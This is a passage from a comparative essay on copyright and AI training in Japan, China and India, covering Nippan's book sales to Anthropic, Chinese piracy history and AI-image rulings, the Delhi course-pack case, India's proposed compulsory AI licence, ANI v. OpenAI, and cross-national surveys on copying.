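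Companies that refuse to follow the code must explain why, but they face no penalty and need not reveal trade secrets. Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the government plans to publish a list of the companies that comply, and that many Japanese internet users were pleased with the effort but doubted that large foreign companies would cooperate. Their doubts are reasonable, because a company that expects a lawsuit has an obvious motive to call its training data a trade secret, and the risk of being left off a government list may not outweigh it. The EU, by contrast, requires companies to publish a summary of their training material.

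### The books a wholesaler sold to Anthropic

Japan's book publishers took up an issue that Article 30-4 and Judge Alsup's ruling both seem to settle in Anthropic's favour. Some documents released in the American authors' lawsuit against Anthropic covered "Project Panama", the company's programme to buy printed books in bulk, and listed a supplier called "Nippan Japan". Nippan is one of Japan's two big book wholesalers, which carry books from publishers to shops.

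On 17 September 2026 the Japan Book Publishers Association wrote to Nippan's parent company to ask whether the sales to Anthropic included its members' books, and what the company thought of selling large quantities overseas without the publishers' permission. The parent company confirmed that one of its businesses had sold books to Anthropic for about a year from December 2024, but said it had not known they were for AI training (Japan Today's *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic*).

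The association also asked the company to stop supplying books for AI training, as Amber V (2026) reports in *Japanese publishers reportedly outraged after domestic company admits to selling large volumes*. A publishing executive said of Nippan, which was supposed to protect publishing culture, "I cannot forgive it for doing something that could undermine that very ...".

The publishers had little legal basis for their objections. They cannot use copyright to control the resale of books, just as game companies could not use it to control sales of used games, and Article 30-4 does not require an AI company to buy the books it trains on.

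The main complaint was about consent. An industry source told Kyodo, in a report carried by Japan Today, that a supplier must get permission from authors and publishers before providing books for AI training. This was more a view of how the trade should behave than a statement of the law. On this view, buying a book covers reading it, and a company that wants to train on it should ask separately.

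The publishers also felt let down by a business partner. They rely on wholesalers to distribute their books, and they set retail prices under contracts that bind wholesalers and shops. The association asked Nippan to explain how it was applying those contracts, according to *出版業界ニュースまとめ#2026/09/25* (Furuhata, 2026). A secondhand dealer in another country could have sold Anthropic the same titles without seeming disloyal.

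Another worry was that Anthropic had cut the spines off the books to scan them and then thrown them away. This did authors no financial harm, since the company had paid for the copies, but it evidently upset people who make books for a living. The destruction may have mattered more once publishers learned that the shipments included many out-of-print or out-of-stock titles. Nippan said that it had shipped everything on a list from Anthropic.

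Nippan's parent set up a committee in October to review the ethics of its transactions, as Nariai (2026) reports in *【続報】日販GHD 取引倫理審査委員会を設置 アンソロピックへの書籍大量販売問題受け*. The publishers were not satisfied, and on 24 November the association asked Nippan to find out from Anthropic whether it had used the books for training, and to open an inquiry desk for authors, according to Entangled Text's *380-publisher Japanese group presses Nippan over out-of-print books sold to Anthropic* (2026). The same article cites a Yomiuri estimate that the sale came to tens of thousands of books.

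The publishers could not forbid the training, so they put pressure on the supplier, with whom they had contracts and a long relationship. In early October the association also released a model contract between publishers and authors that deals with AI, according to HON.jp News Blog's *日販がAnthropicへの書籍販売を認める回答など 日刊出版ニュースまとめ 2026.10.08* (2026). Such a contract can settle who handles an AI company's request to license a book, but it does not bind companies that don't ask for a licence.

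### Permission, free riding and betrayal

The most common complaint in Japan is that AI companies used people's work without permission. The voice actors put it in the name of their campaign, CODA made asking permission the first of its two requests, and the book publishers raised the complaint against a company that had paid for every copy. American and British campaigners also complain about the lack of consent.

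The word "theft" is much less prominent in the Japanese statements. The Yomiuri wrote of free riding. *講談社「野間社長」大激怒／アンソロピックに横流し大量販売／浮利を追う日販GHDが「墓穴」* (2026), in the business monthly FACTA, calls the book sales a betrayal, and its headline uses *yokonagashi*, a word for diverting goods out of their proper channel. That comes close to an accusation of theft, but it is aimed at the Japanese wholesaler, not Anthropic. According to IIPLA's summary of a 2023 survey, 62 per cent of the artists surveyed feared that AI would steal their techniques. But "steal" may not be the survey's word, because the summary is garbled enough to call Arts Workers Japan "Expressions Laborers Japan".

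I would be wary of attributing the milder wording of the Japanese objections to politeness. CODA and the publishers' association were writing formal letters, which tend to sound milder than a slogan on the cover of a protest book, and angry illustrators on social media may well have used stronger words. The law may also matter, because British authors can still urge their government not to legalise theft, whereas Japan's law has permitted AI training for several years.

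Most of these groups want the power to refuse. The newspapers also want damages, and the draft on voices is largely about dignity. Demands for a regular training fee are less prominent than in the American and German campaigns, and Chambers reports few licences for AI training in Japan and no settled market. Unlike the record rental shops, companies that train AI under Article 30-4 owe creators no payment, because Japan has no compulsory licence for training.

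## China: classical copying, piracy and court cases over AI images

Many writers have blamed Chinese piracy on Confucianism. They usually cite *To Steal a Book Is an Elegant Offense* (1995) by the Harvard law professor William Alford. He asked why China never developed an equivalent of copyright, even though it led the world in science for centuries and printed books long before Europe did.

### Alford's two reasons

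Alford's essay *Don't Stop Thinking About... Yesterday*, adapted from his book, describes how Chinese emperors restricted copying. In 835 one of them banned private copies of calendars and almanacs. Emperors claimed to link human affairs with the heavens, so they wanted their own astronomers to control the reckoning of time. In 1009 another emperor ordered private printers to submit books to local officials before publication. Printers who skipped this review could receive a hundred blows with a heavy bamboo rod, and the penalty for copying astronomical charts was exile to a distant border region. But the same laws set no penalty for pirating an ordinary book. Alford concluded that the state wanted to control ideas and cared little about who profited from them.

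European kings also began by regulating printers to suppress dangerous books. But in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Europeans came to believe that authors had a property interest in their work, which they could defend even against the state. Alford found no such belief in imperial China. A printer could ask the local magistrate to stop a pirate, and the magistrate might agree to keep the peace, but the printer had no right to his help.

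Alford's other reason was the Confucian respect for the past. In the *Analects*, Confucius says, "I transmit rather than create; I believe in and love the Ancients." Educated people learned from the classics how to behave, govern and write, so everyone needed access to this heritage, and it seemed improper for a private person to control part of it. Poets borrowed from their predecessors and expected readers to notice. When people urged the painter Shen Zhou (1427–1509) to stop others from forging his work, he replied that he did not begrudge the forgers any benefit they got from it.

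Alford qualified this evidence, noting that the people who urged Shen Zhou to act were evidently worried about copying, and that artists who worked within the tradition could still be original. He also thought economics played a part, since China had little mass production, no companies that could raise large amounts of capital, and a literacy rate of perhaps 20 per cent even in the early twentieth century. But he did not think economics was enough to explain the absence of copyright.

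C4SIF's blog post *To Steal a Book is an Elegant Offense* (2013) presents the title of Alford's book as a Chinese saying. Alford uses the phrase to describe the attitude he wants to explain, in a passage that the historian Jonathan Ocko quotes at the start of his review (Ocko, 1996, *Copying, Culture, and Control*). A similar idea appears in Lu Xun's 1919 story "Kong Yiji", whose hero insists that taking a book does not count as stealing. But he is the laughing stock of the local tavern, as Language Log's *Kong Yiji ("Confucius ABC"), another self-deprecating meme for young Chinese* explains, and he ends up with broken legs as a punishment for stealing books. If Alford had this story in mind, it is poor evidence that Chinese people forgave book thieves, and it is not about copying.

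### Printers who objected to piracy

Some Chinese printers did object to copying. A twelfth-century history book from Sichuan carries a notice that the Cheng family printed it and registered it with the government, and that "no one is permitted to reprint it". Alford treats this notice as a by-product of censorship, but the Chinese copyright scholar Zheng Chengsi saw such notices from the Song dynasty (960–1279) as the beginning of copyright.

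Xiao Baiyang, in the Hungarian law journal Jogelméleti Szemle (2022), describes an official order of 1238 that is harder to explain as censorship. Officials in Zhejiang forbade others to reprint books that the scholar Zhu Mu had compiled and printed himself. They cited his years of hard work, displayed the order in public and sent it to neighbouring Fujian province. Their reasoning resembles the Western argument that authors deserve control over what they worked to make. But Xiao accepts that Zhu Mu received a privilege from officials rather than a right that every author had. China's first copyright statute dates only from 1910 and drew on foreign laws.

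Authors complained too. Shao's *The Promotion of Learning in Chinese History* reports that the twelfth-century scholar Fan Jun took action against a publisher who had falsely put Fan's name on a book. The publisher had to stop selling it, and the printing blocks were destroyed. Yu Xiangdou, a sixteenth-century publisher and novelist, called the pirates of his novels scoundrels and knaves, and complained about how much money he had invested.

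Shao explains the difference from Europe mainly by the structure of the book trade. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a monopoly over printing in return for help with censorship. When that monopoly was about to collapse, the guild's members began to argue that authors naturally owned their work and could sell it to publishers. China had a huge book market but no such guild. In the sixteenth century the town of Jianyang alone had more than a hundred publishing houses. Chinese publishers wanted to stop pirates, but they had no national monopoly to defend, so they had less reason to invent a theory of literary property.

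This is a plausible account of why similar complaints led to different laws. But Shao also argues against strong copyright today, and concludes that copyright can promote learning only without monopoly. The Chinese evidence doesn't establish that, because it shows that a large book trade could manage with weak protection but not that authors would have written less under stronger protection.

Many later writers have used Alford's thesis more crudely than he did. Xiao notes that Alford warned readers to be cautious about cultural explanations, and quotes authors who later called Chinese traditions wholly opposed to intellectual property. Shao, one of Alford's critics, also simplified his view, writing in 2010 that Alford considered Chinese culture hostile to copyright. *Alien to Copyright?* (Shao, 2005) had acknowledged that Alford found some desire for protection in imperial China.

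Ocko admired the book but warned against treating Confucianism as one fixed doctrine. He thought ordinary tradespeople might have been more possessive than painters and scholars, who gained prestige when others copied them. His example was a family restaurant in Chengdu that had guarded its beancurd recipes since the 1920s and shared them only with people who paid a fee and promised not to compete.

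The critics have shown that Shen Zhou's generosity towards forgers was not typical. Painters and publishers both grew up with Confucian teachings, but a gentleman painter could take forgery as flattery, while a publisher who had paid for printing blocks stood to lose money from copying. The critics have not shown that imperial China had copyright in the modern sense, and most do not claim to.

### When Americans were the pirates

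For much of the nineteenth century, American publishers copied foreign books without permission, as American officials later accused China of doing. From 1790 federal law protected American authors but let anyone reprint foreign authors' work. Alford notes that *A Christmas Carol* sold for as little as six cents in the United States and the equivalent of $2.50 in Britain. Charles Dickens wrote in 1842, "I have no hope, whatever, of stopping American Piracy in this ..." Congress did not protect foreign authors until 1891.

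The economist Zorina Khan sees this as a reason to doubt that culture explains piracy at all (Khan, 2024, *Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America*). American authors such as Harriet Beecher Stowe lobbied for an international copyright law, and Congress had received more than a hundred petitions about it by 1875. Congress acted only once the United States was producing books that other countries wanted to copy. Even then, it protected foreign authors' books only if they were manufactured in America, a rule that was meant to help American printers and lasted almost a century.

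This supports the trade explanation, but the comparison with China is not exact. Americans respected their own authors' copyright while they pirated Dickens, whereas Communist China had no general copyright statute for Chinese or foreign authors until 1991. Ocko cites a popular saying from the Cultural Revolution: why should intellectuals sign their work when steelworkers do not sign ingots? That was a political objection to private ownership, and Confucian scholars would have found it strange.

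Prices also mattered. Alford writes that in the early 1990s, law teachers in China typically lived on less than $50 a month, and an American textbook often cost more than that. He thought most would have gone without the books if they could not get pirated copies.

Taiwan may be a better comparison than America because it shares China's Confucian heritage. Ocko cites a survey of five industries that traced 60 per cent of the world's counterfeits to Taiwan in the 1960s and 1970s. Taiwan tightened its laws substantially after the United States threatened its exports in 1992, and by then Taiwanese companies such as the computer maker Acer had their own inventions to protect. Its courts had also improved as the island became more democratic, so trade was probably not the only cause.

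### Dafen's painters and China's lawsuits

Dafen, a former village inside the city of Shenzhen, is famous for hand-painted copies of Van Gogh and other masters. A Hong Kong dealer brought painters there in 1989 to fill export orders, thousands more followed, and the local government promoted the village as a cultural industry. Dafen is weak evidence that Chinese people are unusually accepting of imitation, because for years most of the copies went to Western shops, hotels and homes, and the Western buyers accepted imitation as readily as the painters did. Nor does copying Van Gogh show disregard for copyright, which no longer covers his paintings because he died in 1890.

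Chinese copyright owners have become very willing to sue. China's Supreme People's Court counted about 15,000 new copyright lawsuits in 2009, 51,000 in 2013 and 360,000 in 2021. The number fell to about 250,000 in 2023, still far more than the few thousand that American federal courts receive each year. Penalties have grown too. Since June 2021, courts have been able to award up to 5 million yuan, ten times the previous limit, when an owner cannot prove the exact loss. Khan describes a 2019 case in which people who sold pirated films and television series received prison sentences of four to six years.

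Khan attributes the change to the growth of China's own entertainment industry. The Chinese film *The Wandering Earth* earned about $700 million in 2019, so its makers had a lot to lose from piracy. Khan gives much the same reason for the American reform of 1891.

The lawsuits are weaker evidence about public attitudes. Picture agencies and music companies bring many of them in bulk, against small businesses that used a photograph online or played songs in a karaoke bar. In April 2019 the largest agency, Visual China Group, offered the first photograph of a black hole for sale, although the scientists had released it for free use. Chinese internet users were furious, and the agency had to close its website for a time. They apparently objected to the company claiming more rights than it had, which is compatible with respect for copyright.

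Alford's prediction about enforcement has not held up well. He argued that a state that controls what people may publish could not also have strong intellectual property rights, and that real protection would require a freer political system. China now has far more enforcement without that political change. Ocko came closer in 1996, when he suggested that China might build strong rights for approved ideas. The Communist Party's propaganda department now oversees both copyright and film, so a studio may get effective help against pirates once the censors approve its work.

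### AI pictures in Chinese courts

Chinese judges have protected a picture made with AI. In 2023 a man surnamed Li used Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. A blogger surnamed Liu used the picture, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. Li sued, and that November the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the picture was a copyrightable work and Li was its author.

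The court compared the software to a camera, which also does much of the user's work. Li had chosen and arranged many prompts, adjusted the settings and revised the result, and the judges thought these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgment. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan. They also hoped that copyright protection would encourage people to create with new tools. The U.S. Copyright Office is stricter, and says that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control to be authors.

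The Beijing ruling does not protect every AI picture. The same court rejected a claim, in a case it publicised in 2025, because the plaintiff had no original record of how the picture was made, only a later reconstruction of the process.

Chinese courts have also protected existing characters from AI. Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television, belongs to Tsuburaya Productions, which had licensed the rights in China to a Shanghai company. That company sued the operator of Tab, a website that drew recognisable versions of Ultraman on request. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled that the operator had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. It ordered the operator to block such pictures and pay 10,000 of the 300,000 yuan claimed. But it refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the operator used another company's model and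 had not trained it.

The same Shanghai company won a second case in Hangzhou on different grounds. Users of an AI platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which other users could apply to make new pictures of him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform did not infringe directly by providing the tools, but was liable for helping its users infringe. The character was famous, the infringing material was easy to see, and the platform earned money from the service without taking reasonable precautions. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in December 2024.

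The Hangzhou judges were more lenient about training. They suggested that a developer might be allowed to copy works to train a model if the copying was not aimed at reproducing the works' original expression and did not unreasonably harm their owners. This is similar to Japan's rule, but no Chinese statute contains such an exception. Government measures in force since August 2023 require AI providers to respect intellectual property when they train models, but do not specify whether training needs a licence. Chinese judgments do not normally bind other courts, so another court could decide differently.

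In 2023, four illustrators brought a case that addresses training more directly. They sued the companies behind Trik AI, an image generator connected with Xiaohongshu, where many illustrators post their work. They said the companies had trained it on their pictures without permission, and that some of its output closely resembled those pictures. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024, but no judgment was public by late 2025. The illustrators have a harder task than Ultraman's licensee, who only had to show the judges the images the website generated. They must prove that the model was trained on their pictures and that the law forbids this.

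### Seventeen painters over five years

Illustrators who go to court are unlikely to be typical. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed a less selected group of 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 professionals and six hobbyists, from 2021 to 2025. Each year the painters scored twelve statements from 0 to 10 and gave an interview of up to an hour. Thirteen were still taking part at the end.

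| Average score | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using AI in creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI-generated works need clarifying | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The painters' opinion of AI improved greatly between 2022 and 2024. Fifteen took part in 2022 and 13 in 2024, but the two dropouts do not explain the rise, because the 2024 average would have been about 7 even if both had given a score of zero. In the interviews, words such as "ugly" and "trash" appeared 155 times in 2022 and 34 times in 2023, and had almost disappeared by 2024. The pictures had improved, and many painters felt that colleagues and clients left them no choice. By 2025 they were less excited. Five reported lower pay, fewer jobs or unemployment, and others were tired of pictures that all looked alike.

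The painters grew more concerned about copyright while they were coming to accept AI. The survey covered the copyright and authorship of AI-generated works but not training AI on the painters' own pictures, so the evidence on training comes only from the interviews. One painter worried in 2022 that someone might train a model on his work and that the law offered him no clear protection. Another said that if AI borrowed from her drawings without asking, it was "stealing my future opportunities".

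Illustrators in London or Tokyo could have made the same complaints, and none of the painters quoted appeals to a tradition of shared culture. But 17 volunteers cannot represent Chinese artists, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The study also quotes one painter in 2025 whom it lists as having left after 2022, so one of these details must be wrong.

By 2024, the painter who had spoken of stealing was using AI to make backgrounds and found it extremely convenient. A year later, she said she could produce three game concept drawings a day instead of one a week, but that her salary had barely changed.

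## India: photocopied textbooks and a proposed compulsory licence for AI training

In 2012, students at Delhi University struggled to afford the books on their reading lists, much like the Chinese law teachers who could not afford American textbooks. They bought course packs from Rameshwari Photocopy Services, a campus shop that copied and bound extracts from these books. That August, Oxford University Press, Cambridge University Press and Taylor & Francis sued the shop and the university for copyright infringement.

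### What a course pack cost

The Delhi High Court's appeal judgment, *Chancellor, Masters & Scholars of University of Oxford versus Rameshwari Photocopy Services* (2016), lists the extracts in four packs and the prices of the books. The first pack contained 233 pages from nine books. The university allowed the shop to charge 40 paise a page (a rupee is 100 paise), so copying those pages cost about 93 rupees. The nine paperbacks would have cost more than 29,000 rupees, including 19,068 rupees for a single title.

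The judges put the average price of a book at 2,542 rupees. India's national income per head was then a little over 100,000 rupees a year, so a book at that price cost about 30 per cent of a month's income. The shop said students could not afford the 35 to 40 books on the syllabus, which at the average price would have cost nearly a year's income. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because ten of the 21 prices in the judgment are below 1,000 rupees and income per head in Delhi was nearly three times the national figure.

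The publishers wanted the university to take a licence from the Indian Reprographic Rights Organisation, which collects fees for photocopying, not to make students buy the books. Their lawyer put the cost at 12,000 rupees per college per year. In a college of 1,000 students, that would be 12 rupees each, the price of 30 photocopied pages. Book prices explain why students wanted course packs, but the university fought the case instead of paying for a licence because it disagreed with the publishers about whether teachers should need permission at all.

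### The education exception

Indian law allows a teacher or pupil to reproduce any work "in the course of instruction". The publishers argued that this covered copying during a lesson, but not a shop preparing packs in advance to sell. In October 2012 the court ordered the shop to stop selling the packs until it had considered the matter further.

Justice Rajiv Sahai Endlaw of the Delhi High Court dismissed the suit in *Chancellor, Masters & Scholars of the University of Oxford Vs Rameshwari Photocopy* (2016) on 16 September 2016. He held that instruction starts when a teacher prepares the syllabus and lasts for the whole academic session, and that the university's use of a contractor to run the machines made no difference.

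Endlaw recalled that when he studied law, students took turns copying out chapters by hand in the library. He reasoned that if this was lawful, doing it faster with a machine could not be an offence. But copying by hand was slow, which limited how much anyone copied. Japanese courts had been stricter about the high-speed dubbing machines in record rental shops.

He also wrote, in a passage that Conventus Law (2016) quotes, that copyright is "not an inevitable, divine, or natural right" and exists to stimulate the arts for the public's benefit. The passage follows, almost word for word, an article that the American judge Pierre Leval published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1990, so the view is not distinctively Indian.

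On 9 December 2016 two appeal judges agreed with Endlaw about the meaning of "in the course of instruction", but added that the copying must be fair. In teaching, that meant copying no more than the purpose of the course justified. The judges set no limit on pages or percentages, and declined to apply the four American fair use factors. They sent the case back for a trial on whether the courses needed the extracts and whether the shop could copy whole books. The second question arose because a court inspector had found eight books copied in full. Meanwhile the shop could go on selling course packs if it kept records of them. The trial never took place, because the publishers withdrew their suit in March 2017.

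The appeal judges thought the publishers lost few sales to the packs, since no student would buy thirty or forty reference books. They also suggested that better education would eventually create more book buyers. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody had tested them. The judges declined to base their decision on the needs of poor countries, which they called a matter for the legislature. They said they preferred to interpret the statute with "the tools of grammar".

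### Who took which side

Two associations that campaign for access to knowledge, one of them a students' group, joined the case as defendants. More than 300 academics, including some whose books were in the packs, signed an open letter asking the publishers to drop the suit. The economist Amartya Sen, an Oxford University Press author, made a similar appeal. The academic Bannerman (2016) called the first ruling groundbreaking in *Delhi High Court Issues Historic Decision for Access to Knowledge and Education*, published on the blog of Cambridge University Press, one of the publishers that had lost.

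Indian publishers' associations supported the foreign publishers, whose lawyer warned of a "death knell" for the business, so there were Indians on both sides of the dispute over free copies and royalties. Academics usually earn little from their books and benefit from being read, whereas publishers depend on sales and licence fees.

Padmanabhan (2016) complained in *Reading It Wrong* that people had drawn extreme conclusions from the first verdict. The exception covers only teachers and pupils, and a Delhi court had earlier refused to apply it to a commercial publisher of study guides.

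### One nation, one licence, one payment

Indian copyright law has exceptions for teachers and pupils but none specifically for AI training. In December 2025, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees India's Copyright Office, published a committee's proposal for a compulsory licence. According to DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), most technology companies it consulted wanted an exception that would let them train on protected works, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. The committee rejected both because it thought voluntary licences would be too costly to negotiate on the scale AI training requires, and a broad exception would leave creators unpaid.

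Indian law already had a similar rule for broadcasters. Since 2012, they have been able to play published music without the owner's consent if they pay an officially set rate.

BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* summarises the AI proposal, which would let a company train a model on any work it could lawfully access. The company would not have to ask the owner, and the owner could not refuse. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) explains that the company would owe nothing until it launched a commercial product. It would then pay a percentage of its worldwide revenue from that product. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage, and courts could review it.

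The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Its members would be collecting societies, one for each class of work. A novelist who did not belong to a society could still register her books to receive royalties. Companies that already earn money from models trained on protected works would also have to pay, making the obligation partly retroactive.

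Dividing the royalties fairly would be difficult. According to Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime*, developers would have to file summaries of the types and sources of their training data. These might help to divide royalties between music and books, but they could hardly show how much one novel had contributed to a model. Dividing royalties between classes of work depends on disclosure, and the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, an Indian university research centre, discusses the two together in its comments on the proposal.

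Basing the royalty on worldwide revenue is also contentious. A company would owe the same percentage on a subscription sold in Chicago as on one sold in Mumbai. If other countries copied the scheme, the company could owe royalties on the same income in several countries.

### Objections from both sides

Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented from the proposal. It wanted an exception for both commercial and non-commercial training on lawfully accessed works, with an opt-out much like Europe's. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology nevertheless supported the compulsory licence.

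The title of the legal scholar Scaria's paper, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026), raises another concern by comparing the licence fee to a tax. The comparison is reasonable, because a company would pay a share of its revenue whether its model depended heavily on Indian novels or hardly used them. But levies on blank discs are similarly rough, and lawmakers in many countries have accepted that in exchange for a system that costs little to run.

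Rights holders dislike the proposal because it would take away their power to refuse. The American Copyright Alliance (2026) told the Indian government that compulsory licences "severely devalue copyrighted works" and impose one solution on very different industries. An owner who can't refuse has little power to bargain for a better price. This matters most to owners with something scarce to sell, such as a large news archive or a famous singer's recordings. A little-known poet could rarely negotiate with an AI company anyway, and might earn more from even a small automatic payment.

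The payment would not help a poet who does not want an AI model to learn from her work. In its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in makes this objection on behalf of creators in general, complaining that they would lose their autonomy, with no way to opt in or out. It also worries about programmers who publish code for free on condition that others share what they build with it. Under a compulsory licence, a company could train a closed commercial product on that code and pay a royalty that the programmers never wanted.

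The proposal made little visible progress in 2026. The government extended the consultation from early January to 6 February, according to Storyboard18 (2026). The committee had promised a second paper by about the same time, on whether AI-generated works deserve copyright and who is liable for infringing output. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the second paper had still not appeared. An official said in December 2025 that the government was working to change the law within three years, so the delay does not necessarily mean it has given up.

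### ANI v. OpenAI

Meanwhile, an Indian judge has interpreted existing law in a way that gives rights holders less than the committee offered. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles. On 24 July 2026, after 32 hearings, Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop using the articles while the case continues.

According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, Bansal held that OpenAI had copied ANI's articles when it stored them temporarily for training. But he provisionally accepted that this was fair dealing, an exception that covers only the purposes listed in the statute. One of these is "private or personal use, including research". OpenAI argued that the statute does not expressly exclude commercial use, though it is surprising that this purpose should cover a company building a commercial product.

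Geist (2026) writes in *From CCH to ChatGPT* that a 2004 ruling by Canada's Supreme Court, which also involved photocopying, played a key role in the decision. A law library had copied legal texts for lawyers, and the Canadian judges held that research can qualify for a copyright exception even if it is done for profit. They also treated exceptions as users' rights, to be interpreted generously. Much of Bansal's reasoning therefore came from North America, as did Endlaw's description of copyright.

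The weakness of ANI's evidence also contributed to the ruling. According to BananaIP, OpenAI argued that ANI's examples of ChatGPT's answers concerned articles published after the models' training data ended. Such answers could show that ChatGPT had looked something up, but not that it had memorised an article. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a narrow escape for OpenAI.

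Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal also considered the public interest, and thought an injunction would harm Indian AI developers and millions of ChatGPT users, many of whom pay nothing. Bansal wrote that AI development would be "economically unviable" if developers needed licences from multiple sources. This is a good argument against making them negotiate with every publisher, but a much weaker one against the committee's plan, which would require only one licence.

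The photocopy rulings also give OpenAI only limited support, because the judges assumed that students could never have bought all the books, whereas AI companies can pay for news and sometimes do.

CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* reports that the Federation of Indian Publishers, the music industry and digital news publishers sided with ANI. The Federation had also supported the foreign publishers in the photocopy case. As in Britain, people's positions largely matched their business interests.

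Bansal said that his findings would not affect the final outcome. However, SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) warns that interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have far more influence than their formal status suggests. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law allows fair dealing, not the broader American fair use. In September 2026 the court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

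### The Indian proposal and Japanese record rental

The committee's plan resembles the arrangement under which Japanese shops rented out records, since both let a business use works in return for payment.

| | Japanese record rental | Indian AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | For up to a year (performers and record producers) | None |
| Basis of payment | Number of rentals | Share of worldwide revenue |
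| Who sets the rate | Rights holders and shops, by negotiation | Government-appointed committee |
| Collecting body | Three organisations | One, with a member society for each class of work |
| Division of the money | By estimated rentals of each title | Through the societies, to members and others who register |

Rights holders also had a weak legal position in both countries. If Bansal's view is upheld on appeal, Indian publishers may come to accept a compulsory royalty, as Japanese record companies accepted rental fees, because existing law would give them nothing for this kind of training.

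The comparison with album rental fails first on how to divide the money. Rental customers chose specific albums, and the shop's computer recorded each rental. An AI company uses millions of works at once, and nobody can count how often a model draws on each. Liang and Lu's mathematical result suggests that removing any single work from the training data may hardly change the model, so a royalty based strictly on each work's contribution could pay most authors almost nothing.

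Rental shops needed new albums that people wanted to hear, and their customers sometimes later bought records. An AI model, by contrast, can produce songs and articles that compete with the ones it learned from, so a share of its revenue might not make up for the work that creators lose.

Finally, the Japanese shops negotiated with organisations they would have to deal with for years and could not move their customers abroad, whereas foreign AI companies can train their models outside India. The government's main leverage over these companies is access to the Indian market, but cutting off a company that refused to pay would also cut off the Indian users whom Bansal wanted to protect.

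## Experiments and surveys that compare countries

Laws and lawsuits provide little evidence of whether a student in Yunnan and a student in Seattle would judge the same act of copying differently. A few researchers have asked people in several countries the same questions. Nearly all of their studies leave out Japan, so most of the evidence on "Asian" attitudes comes from Singapore and China.

### Children and copycats

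In *'No fair, copycat!'*, Olson and Shaw (2011) asked children aged 7, 9 and 11, and some adults, about a character who copied someone else's drawing. Every age group liked the copier less than a character who made an original drawing. They also liked the copier less than one who drew an identical picture by chance, so the likeness alone did not bother them. A second study looked at children aged 3 to 6 to find out when this dislike of copying begins. The Psychologist, a British magazine, noted that the cause was still unclear. Children might come to dislike copying as their minds develop, or because schools teach them rules about it.

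If adults teach the dislike, it might appear later, or not at all, in a country that puts less emphasis on owning ideas. Yang, Shaw, Garduno and Olson tested this with children aged 3 to 6 in the United States, Mexico and China. They chose the United States for its strong protection of intellectual property, China because its protection was recent, and Mexico as a country in between.

The University of Washington's *No one likes a copycat, no matter where you live* (2014) describes an experiment in which each child watched three 30-second videos in their own language. In each video, one puppet peeked at what another was drawing, then drew an identical picture, a similar one with different colours and shapes, or a completely different one. The child rated how good or bad the puppets were.

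The five- and six-year-olds in all three countries rated the copycat negatively. The younger children differed by country, but not in the order their countries' laws would suggest. Mexican three- and four-year-olds preferred the puppet who drew something different, while American and Chinese children of that age hardly distinguished between that puppet and the copycat. The youngest Chinese children preferred the exact copier to the puppet who drew something similar. Olson suggested that small children may be confused because adults tell them to have new ideas but also to copy the letter A exactly.

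This is good evidence against the claim that Chinese children grow up thinking copying is fine. But attitudes could still diverge later, when children are old enough to buy music or hear their parents talk about prices. The copying in the videos was also closer to plagiarism than to copyright infringement. None of the puppets lost money, and a teenager who tapes a rented CD does not claim to have written the songs. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) cite research in which people condemned plagiarism even when nobody lost money, but judged infringement less harshly than the theft of physical property. Children who disapprove of copying at six may therefore still copy CDs without guilt when they are older.

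### American and Singaporean students

In the best-known comparison of adults, *The Morality of Software Piracy* (1990), Swinyard, Rinne and Kau surveyed 221 students at an American university and 150 at the National University of Singapore, mostly in business management. The Singaporeans knew more about software copyright but felt less guilty about breaking it and were considerably more willing to do so.

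The students also imagined that they needed an $800 program to finish an important project. Their employer would not pay for it, but a friend offered to let them copy it. They could refuse, copy the program and destroy the copy afterwards, keep the copy for other work, or sell copies to other people. The students ranked combinations of these choices with different results, such as a promotion or a benefit to thousands of people in their community. From the rankings, the researchers calculated a score for each choice, with higher scores for choices the students liked more.

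| Choice | American students | Singaporean students |
|---|---|---|
| Do not copy or use the program | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| Copy it and destroy the copy after use | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Copy it and keep the copy | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| Copy it and sell copies | −0.66 | −0.45 |

The Singaporeans and Americans disagreed about keeping a copy but agreed that selling copies was the worst choice. Most Americans in the 1988 survey on home taping made a similar distinction between private copying and selling. The Singaporeans also gave more weight than the Americans to benefits for their family and community (about 1.1 against 0.7), but the two groups differed little in the weight they gave to benefits for themselves (0.74 against 0.64).

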